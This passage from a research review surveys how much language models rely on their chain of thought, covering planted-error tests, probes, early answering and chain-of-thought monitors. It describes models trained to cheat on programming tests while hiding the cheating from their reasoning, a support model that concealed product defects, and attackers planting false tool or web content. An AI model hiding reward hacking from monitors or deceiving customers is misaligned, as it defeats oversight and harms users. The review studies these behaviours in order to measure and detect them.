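In the Qwen3 family, models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and models with 14 billion followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the edit had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy at tracking the boxes before the edit. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that can't carry out a swap can't carry an error forward. But when Xin counted only problems on which the model had tracked the boxes correctly before the edit, the smallest Qwen3 models still followed it only 39% to 44% of the time.

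The tasks differ in what a model can do without writing. On problems with four or more swaps, every model capable of the task did no better than guessing when it had to answer immediately. To recover from the edit, a model would have had to redo all the earlier swaps without writing them down. On GSM8K, the planted equation contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate the damaged step. Xin therefore argues that any claim about reliance and model size must account for how hard the task is for the model.

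Together, these results suggest a more precise version of the 2023 rule. A model relies on its chain most when it can carry out the steps in writing but cannot reach the answer without doing so. Reliance is low if the model can do the task without a chain or is too weak to follow its own steps. This would explain why reliance in the 2023 series often peaked at 13 billion parameters, and why, on AQuA, the largest Llama 2 model relied on its chain more than the smallest did.

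By the same reasoning, reliance on a given task should eventually fall as models improve. This may have begun with the shortest box-puzzle problems. Without a chain of thought, the fine-tuned Qwen3 models solved 9% of two-swap problems at 0.6 billion parameters and 58% at 14 billion. Xin expects reliance on such short chains to fall as accuracy without a chain rises.

### Why following a wrong step is also a risk

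When a model follows its chain, a reader can trace a wrong answer to the line that caused it. In one of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The experimenters changed the sum in the chain from 56 to 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. A reader who checks the addition can find the mistake and see how it changed the answer. If the model had ignored the false sum and answered 28, the same check would have led the reader to doubt a correct answer. Finding no mistakes in a chain would be equally uninformative if the model had not used it to reach its answer.

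The drawback is that the model did not catch the mistake itself. Jia and Mu point out that a monitor can prevent the wrong answer only if it intervenes before the model finishes. Models are most likely to follow a bad step on tasks that are hard for them, where they also most need checking. Those tasks may well be hard for the monitor too.

Wrong steps can also come from outside the model. An AI agent may take in a faulty result from a software tool, a false statement from a web page or a mistaken chain of thought from another agent, and an attacker could plant any of these. A model that can solve the task without the text has some protection against such errors, much more than one that depends on it. The text edit that worked best on Gemma was simply to assert a wrong answer with confidence.

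Errors near the start of a chain are the most harmful. For Gemma, error propagation was 33.5% when the corrupted step came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% when it came halfway and 22.5% at three quarters. Jia and Mu attribute part of this decline to later errors having fewer remaining steps to affect. A monitor that waits for the complete chain will therefore read the most harmful errors long after the model has begun to build on them.

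## When during the reasoning the answer is settled

An answer can depend on only one part of a chain of thought. Jia and Mu saw a hint of this in Gemma, which followed a planted error less often when the error came later in the chain. The opening may determine the answer, which then stays the same as the model keeps writing. The 2023 tests averaged reliance over the whole chain, so to find where the answer settles, researchers look at each point separately.

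A model can write a lot of text after its answer is settled. In *Concise-9B* (2026), Lorup studied Qwen3.5-9B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the model's reasoning tokens came after its answer had stopped changing. On a more varied set, the share was 64%.

### Three ways to date the answer

In one method, early answering, researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence or paragraph and make the model answer at that point. They compare each of these answers with the one the model gave after its full chain.

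Another method trains a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe using the activations at a single token correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice answers only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, predicted them correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain. Probes don't interrupt the model, but the model may not use the information they decode.

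The third method gives the text so far to a second language model, called a monitor, and asks it which answer the first model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option. This method therefore measures when a reader could tell what the answer will be, whereas forced answers and probes measure when the model could give it.

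A model can also produce the right answer before it settles on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the point at which a model can first give the right answer if asked from the point from which it always gives that answer. Suppose the right answer is D, and a model forced to answer at five successive cuts in its chain gives C, D, C, D, D. It could answer D at the second cut but settled on D only at the fourth. Identifying the fourth cut as the settling point requires the complete chain.

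### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where most require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where most require several steps of reasoning.

On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, while the monitor could do so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that its activations already reveal.

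They summarise the difference as a performativity rate. For each method, they plot accuracy against position in the chain, fit a smooth curve and take its slope at every 5% of the chain. Averaged over these positions,

performativity rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

In a hypothetical example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the chain, and the monitor's from 30% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the rate is 0.5. A rate of 0 means that each additional step raises both accuracies equally. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

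| Model | Questions | Rate, probe | Rate, forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is limited because it measures changes in the gap between probe and monitor, not the gap's size. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also produce a rate of 0. The probes were trained only on MMLU, so they may have missed some answers on GPQA-Diamond. But that can't explain the contrast between the two sets of questions, because forced answers need no training and also show it.

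Two of R1's chains for MMLU questions illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability hardly changed. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first gave the highest probability to an option that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions of Python differ and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

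Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models trained on R1's output. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Accuracy started higher for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and highest for R1. The three middle sizes differed little from one another, but this comparison is weak because most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed to find the answer, possibly because their training was unstable. The overall pattern fits the rule that a model relies less on its chain when it can do the task without one.

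### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which might reflect real uncertainty or only a learned style. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step at which R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. In the 215 of 522 MMLU chains where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, these events occurred 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

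The researchers conclude that such changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Their figures support a weaker claim, since changes of mind were about twice as common in these less confident chains but still occurred in the confident ones. The changes also didn't reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a jump as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the jump. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted as close.

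If the answer settles early and a probe can detect this, a model could stop reasoning at that point. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping R1 when the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold cut token use by 50% and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. Elsewhere they report reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so the reduction depends on the threshold and on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

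### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which a model commits to an answer. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ, which is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after i sentences. The contribution of sentence i is the change in confidence it produces, and the commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest contribution:

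Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the value of i for which Δᵢ is largest

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 before a five-sentence chain begins, and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.93 after each successive sentence (invented figures). The third sentence adds 0.62, and no other adds more than 0.05. The boundary is therefore the third sentence, 60% of the way through the chain.

The forced answers after the boundary were almost always the final one, so the largest jump rarely led to a guess that the model later dropped. The jump also tended to stand out. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B, solved MATH-500 problems, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

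The boundary's position differed greatly between models. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The tasks were MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the two sides of the boundary matter differently by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for the AIME problems. They changed a randomly chosen share of the numbers, each by 1 to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they corrupted the text up to the boundary and deleted everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and corrupted only the text after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

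| Numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly uneven. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. When they corrupted the earlier text, the corrupted text was the only reasoning it could read. Keeping the later text in both conditions would have made the comparison more even, but that text often repeats the answer, so the model could have copied it.

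Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This seems too strong, because corrupting half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers (bottom row of the table). The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, but still relied on it to some extent.

The wording does not show where the boundary lies. Sentences that open with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before it in all three models tested. This is compatible with the finding about R1's changes of mind, which came from comparing confident chains with less confident ones and did not reliably link those changes to particular moments within a chain.

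### How often the answer changes

Forced answers can also show how many times a model changes its answer during the chain. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected forced answers after every sentence of the chain on four kinds of task: answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numerical answers, choosing one tool from a list, and writing a query for a search engine. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end of the chain.

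| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 87.3% | 93.0% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 55.4% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 68.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% | 88.4% |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 18.2% | 31.2% | 9.9% | 8.0% |

On average across all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed depended heavily on the task. The model nearly always chose the same tool with or without reasoning, but its numerical answer changed on about four questions in five. Removing the whole chain lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on numerical ones.

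Some of this difference comes from the form of the answer, since chance matches are much more common with four options than with numerical answers. Many of the changes were also brief. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer typically changed and then reverted within three sentences a few times per chain. Datta and colleagues smoothed out these flips when calculating their overall averages.

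An answer that never changes can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, accuracy was only 5.2%, yet the first forced answer stayed the same throughout the chain on 39% of questions. On AIME 2026, accuracy was 72.7%, and the first forced answer stayed the same on only 27%. A model may settle early on a wrong answer when it can't solve a problem, so a settled answer isn't enough to show that the question was easy.

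Forecasting is another task on which reasoning often doesn't change the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that for 67% of questions, a model's immediate forecast matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty when explaining why some answers settle earlier than others, whereas Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more. Much of this disagreement probably comes from which questions each group counted.

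Scalena and colleagues wanted to study chains that contributed something, so they dropped every chain for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also dropped chains that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. But when a model can answer correctly without reasoning, which happens mostly on easy questions, its answer is usually settled before the first sentence of the chain.

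Excluding questions that a model can answer immediately can hide the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model can immediately answer 80 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 100 hard ones, and settles on its answer to each of the others 40% of the way through the chain. The average settling point across all questions is 8% for the easy set and 36% for the hard set. With the immediately answered questions excluded, it is 40% for both.

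The two findings can therefore both be true. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model needs its chain, while the model's style of reasoning influences how far through the chain it settles on an answer when it does need one. Scalena and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's chains were more than twice as long when the model made a confident wrong guess before reaching its answer. They suggest that more complex tasks may involve less performative reasoning.

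The settling point, measured as a share of the chain, also depends on how much the model writes after settling. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct chains, and on the hard problems the share of tokens after the settling point fell from 54% to 41%. Most of the change came from cutting the later text, because the part before the settling point shrank by only 12% over all the problems measured. By Scalena and colleagues' measure, the trained model would seem to commit later, even though it settled after slightly fewer tokens. This could also explain some of the difference between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b.

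Other experiments suggest that both the task and the model matter:

- In the table of answer changes above, the figures differ by at most 35 points between models on the same task, but by at least 68 points between tasks for the same model.
- Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The first written answer came much earlier in the chain on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems.
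- *Settle* (2026) found a difference between model families on the same MATH-500 problems. Among chains that settled early on the correct answer, the median settling point was about 20% of the way through for two Qwen3 models and 32% for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, testing nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the activations already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had already stated it. The two checks agreed on 62% of steps on average. Agreement was low for every model on the planning task ProsQA (4% to 37%) and fairly high for every model on GPQA-Diamond (70% to 81%). The researchers found no significant difference between the averages of the four main models.

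Those averages hide large differences between models on particular tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the match was 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13% for Gemma 3 27B. Model family does not explain this either, because the match was 90%, 19% and 90% for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The differences within one family may arise partly because the method reads some models' activations better than others'. Jia and Mu say reliance depends on both how hard a task is for the model and how the model was trained, which fits these results better than either factor alone.

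### Forced answers that do not last

A model stopped partway through its reasoning and asked for an answer may give one it has not worked out. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested how much such answers depend on the wording of the request. They cut chains of thought for competition mathematics problems and, at each cut, asked for the answer in two wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% of the time in the final third.

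A model can also repeat the same early forced answer several times and later change it. On one MATH-500 problem, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when it was allowed to continue. Across two models and three benchmarks, half of the chains produced three matching answers in a row within the first tenth of their length. The first answer given three times in a row was correct only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the complete chains.

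This objection is weaker against studies that determine in hindsight when an answer was settled. They count an answer as settled only after its last change, which excludes placeholders the model later abandons. The wording of the request for an answer could still shift the exact position. Probes avoid that problem, and their results showed the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond as forced answers did.

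The objection is much more serious for methods that stop the model as soon as its forced answers agree. Mo and colleagues examined a rule that stopped the model after 12 matching answers and saved 32% of the tokens. It ended 216 chains on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. The model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these chains, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 16.

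Others have measured similar losses in accuracy. *CALM* (2026) found that stopping at the first agreement gave 46.0% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 56.4% for the full chain. Lorup found that stopping after three matching answers lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points. Confidence is a better signal for when to stop than repetition. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a rule based on the model's confidence in its answer lost 0.5 points when saving 28% of the tokens, while the best rule based on agreement lost 6.0 points for the same saving.

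### Whether later checking is useless

Much of what a reasoning model writes after reaching an answer is checking, and most of it doesn't change the answer. Kang and colleagues identified every possible final answer stated in a chain of thought and compared each one with the next. The answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and for most models, it went from wrong to right less than 2% of the time. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly found that 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed earlier work.

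It does not follow that the checks are useless. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check will find nothing to correct in 90% of runs. The value of checking lies in the other 10%, so no single run in which the first answer was right can reveal it. Over many runs,

gain in accuracy = P(first answer wrong) × P(checking corrects it) − P(first answer right) × P(checking spoils it)

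Suppose a model's answers are 90% accurate before it checks them, and checking corrects a fifth of the wrong answers and doesn't change any right ones (these figures are invented). Accuracy rises to 92%, although checking leaves the answer unchanged in 98% of runs.

Identifying the settling point in hindsight, as the last change of answer, hides this benefit. By definition, no text after that point changes the answer, so a check that corrects a mistake always counts as reasoning before the answer settled, but the same kind of check counts as surplus when it finds nothing wrong.

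A better test is to stop the model at its first written answer on every question, even when that answer is wrong. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, they saved 30% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The largest drop was 5.8 points, on AIME 2025. Across their eight models, the text after the first answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and made up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

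Checks of intermediate steps seem to improve the final answer more than checks of the complete solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per chain and 6.1 checks of the complete solution. When a check of an intermediate step led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Most checks of the complete solution ended by restating it, whether it was right or wrong.

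Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text has no function. Their method measures only how that text affects a forced answer, so it could miss other roles, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a follow-up question.

In Lorup's training experiment, the trained model used about a third fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 test problems, and its accuracy stayed within one point of the original's. But when both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, the trained one solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance. Fifteen of those 25 were in competition mathematics, where the chains were longest.

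## How training and prompting change reliance on the same task

Model families differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows why one model relies on its chain of thought more than another. Training is a likely cause, and researchers test it by giving the same questions to models with different training, retraining a single model, or changing only the prompt.

### Three kinds of training

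In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and analytical reasoning. Three of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to follow requests but not to write long chains of thought. Two were reasoning models. The other three were distilled, meaning they had learned to reason by imitating text from a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1.

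Each model answered once before its chain of thought and once after it. The distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

The distilled models probably changed so many answers because their first answers were poor. A blind guess among four options would differ from the final answer 75% of the time, close to the 65% rate for these models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that these models were much less certain before they began to write. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar final accuracy while changing few answers, so the distilled models depended more on their chains but were not necessarily more accurate.

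The researchers also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. It stayed almost flat for instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. It rose for distilled models, often sharply at the last step. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B showed a mostly flat probability, while QwQ-32B's changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

To compare influence with faithfulness, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and studied the cases in which the model switched to that option. In two distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer rose during chains that never acknowledged the cue. The cue presumably shaped the chain, which then led the model to the answer. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested answer was high throughout, even when the chain cited the cue as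 a reason for the answer. Whether a chain acknowledges the cue therefore doesn't reliably show whether the chain influenced the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models learned general procedures from R1's worked solutions. They also suggest that these models were under less pressure to write chains that people like, because they had no further training on human feedback. The researchers did not test either idea, and the models they compared differ in more than their final stage of training.

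### Rewarding only the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made a cleaner comparison by measuring the same model before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Their measure of reliance, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), resembles the area over the curve from the 2023 tests. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T tokens in the chain, then

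CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Gains in accuracy did not predict gains in CIR (the rank correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance), although CIR usually rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

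A second experiment suggests why reliance fell. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without a chain. On tasks where the reasoning-trained model's chains were unimportant to its answers and uninformative to an outside reader, training without a chain worked better by 5 points on average. On the other tasks, training with a chain worked better by 18 points. The model had apparently learned to do the first group of tasks in its forward pass, so the reward did not encourage using the chain.

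The same reward can lead to high or low reliance, depending on whether the model already writes useful chains of thought. For eight tasks on which CIR had ended near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After the same reinforcement learning, CIR ended at about 0.4 with 64 examples and about 0.05 with none. Accuracy also improved, from roughly 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

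Training changes reliance less when a model can only solve the task through its chain of thought. On the box-swapping puzzle, Xin compared Qwen3 models that had only their initial training with versions trained further. The two versions followed an edited arrangement almost equally often at 4 billion parameters and above, differing by at most 3 points. At 1.7 billion, the gap was 28 points, but the further-trained model was also much better at tracking the boxes. Xin switched off Qwen3's long thinking passages, so this result does not cover models that reason at length.

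*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) gives a less direct answer because it scores reliance and consistency together. It inserts misleading reasoning into a model's chain of thought, then requires both that the insertion changes the model's reasoning or answer and that the model never switches position without explaining why. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning lowered the combined score in some model families. But most failures on the benchmark were unexplained switches, so a lower score does not show that reliance fell.

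### A distilled model that resists errors

Jia and Mu's test with one corrupted step gave unusual results for a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table compares it with Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Accuracy, distilled | Error propagation, distilled | Accuracy, Gemma | Error propagation, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% | 74.8% | 22.3% |
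| BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 16.8% | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The distilled model followed fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K, the reverse of the order for Gemma and Llama. This is consistent with the link between accuracy and error propagation, because the distilled model was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, and its error propagation rises as its accuracy falls across all three collections. Jia and Mu instead describe the reversal as a break in that link. The anomaly is the model's low rates, since it was much less accurate than Gemma on MMLU yet followed about an eighth as many errors.

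They offer two explanations. The first is that they kept only responses with at least four steps after the model's thinking passage, which excluded many easy multiple-choice questions. That could distort the comparison between collections, but removing easy questions should raise error propagation on MMLU, not lower it. The second is that reasoning training taught the model to check its work. This fits the low rates better, though the model would have learned to do this by imitating R1's text, not through its own reinforcement learning.

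There are other possible reasons for the low rates. Jia and Mu corrupted steps that came after the thinking passage. If that passage was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the right answer from it, as DeepSeek-R1 could have when Fu and colleagues replaced its visible steps. Jia and Mu's sampling method also lowered the model's accuracy, so the model may be more capable than the table suggests. It is also unclear from the labels how often the model checked itself, because the split between bypass and self-correction depends on the judge's prompt.

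### Seven ways to disturb a chain

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide stronger evidence of checking because they edited the thinking passage itself. They tested nine models, most of them distilled, on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model could solve. They cut each chain 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and had the model continue eight times:

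- Two harmless edits: adding a step by another model, or paraphrasing the whole chain so far.
- Two kinds of noise: filling the last step with random characters, or replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three misleading edits: adding a wrong step, inserting an invented mathematical fact, or replacing the last step with the start of a chain on an unrelated topic.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models were robust on nearly every problem, whatever the edit. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

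Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain after an edit. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the problems when it continued the smallest model's chains. The smallest model was robust on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, compared with 65% when it continued its own.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait, that's not quite right", became much more common just after an edit and returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. Paraphrasing reduced this to 6.8% in the rewritten part, and the models kept the more assertive style when they continued, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, and early paraphrasing made most models' chains much shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. However, paraphrasing is not quite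 comparable with the other edits, because it rewrote everything up to the cut, whereas they affected only one step.

They also tested the effect of doubt directly by adding the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic chains. When the edit was the start of an unrelated chain 10% of the way through, the share of problems on which models were robust rose by 20.5 points. After a wrong step or an invented fact, it rose by only about one point or less. Prompting doubt clearly helped models return to the question, but there is little evidence that it helped them find mistakes. Models already recovered from mistakes so often that there was little room for improvement.

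Models also write more text when they recover. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chain by 53% to 167% in seven of the models and by more than 600% in the other two. Inserting a wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% in every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus. That model's chains grew by about 400% even after a harmless extra step, so their growth is probably a poor measure of how much extra text recovery takes.

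### Needing the chain but not every step

A model that checks its work can correct a planted error and still rely on its chain of thought. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 20 of 100 problems without a chain and 90 with one. An experimenter plants an error in each of the 90 successful chains. In 85 of them the model rereads the question and redoes the step correctly in writing. It follows the error in the other five, which is under 6%, but removing the chain would lower its accuracy by 70 points. The model still relies on the chain because it writes the correction there and builds later steps on it.

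Experiments on distilled models fit this account. When von Recum and colleagues edited the models' chains of thought and let them keep writing, the models recovered from nearly all of the edits. But similar models lost more than 50 points on MATH-500 when He and colleagues replaced the whole chain with filler and made them answer at once.

Checking works only if the model can find or rebuild what the edit removed. In Xin's box puzzle, where that meant redoing every earlier swap, no model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time. A reasoning model might do better by working through the swaps again in writing. In the seven-edit study, models recovered well overall on the logic problems, which included tracking seven shuffled objects. But those edits were easier to spot than the ones in the box puzzle, which left a valid arrangement of letters.

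### Splitting a question into parts

Prompting can change reliance without retraining. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways of having a model split a question into smaller ones. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, then compares the dates. In one version, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate conversation that does not contain the original question, then combines the answers to reach a conclusion.

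The table compares both versions against an ordinary chain of thought, averaged over the same four tasks. Sensitivity to truncation is the area over the early-answering curve, as a percentage.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to truncation | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
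| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Reliance rose on both tests when the model answered the subquestions separately. When it answered them in one text, reliance rose clearly only on the mistakes test. One likely reason is that a mistake in a subanswer is harder to ignore. For example, if the text gives 2006 for The Shins, the comparison gives the opposite result.

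Separate conversations also kept the user's suggestion away from the subquestions, which probably explains why it did less harm under factored decomposition. But factored decomposition was less accurate than an ordinary chain. The model scored 79.7% with example questions but no written reasoning, and factored decomposition improved on that score by only about a third as much as an ordinary chain did.

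### Training for reliance and monitorability

A more direct approach is to reward reliance during training. Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward for a correct answer. This raised CIR without expert examples and left accuracy about the same. However, a model could earn this reward by becoming less able to answer early rather than by reasoning better.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aim to make chains more useful to an observer, but their reward is also close to a measure of reliance. For each question q, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward for a chain c with output a is

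[log P(a | q, c) − log (average of P(a | q, c′) over all the sampled chains c′)] / (number of tokens in a)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three other chains. The average over all four is 0.3, so the numerator is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be 0. A separate penalty discourages changes in P(a | q, c), the way the model turns a given chain into an output. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

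Anwar and colleagues measured CIR in two models that earlier training had made hard to monitor. One wrote programs that cheated to pass the visible tests, and it kept the cheating out of its chain of thought. The other, a customer-support model, concealed product defects.

| Model | CIR before | CIR after | Bad behaviour detected before | Bad behaviour detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.022 | 0.135 | 1.4% | 37.4% |
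| Customer support | 0.034 | 0.094 | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Reliance rose in both cases, by factors of 6.1 and 2.8. For scale, a model that gave its final answer a probability of 0.5 through the first half of the chain and 1 through the second would score about 0.11. Part of the rise in the programming model may be due to a drop in how often it cheated, from 86% of the time before training to 27% after. At the original rate, shortening the chain could seldom change the kind of program it wrote, which is what CIR measured here.

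Training improved the programming model mainly by teaching it to write good chains, which the original model could already use. The original model wrote correct programs 12.0% of the time with its own chains and 47.6% of the time with chains from the trained model, close to the trained model's 48.2%.

The evidence is weaker for models without such damage. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error. On ethical judgements, it rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt hinted at an answer, but these increases could also be due to chance.

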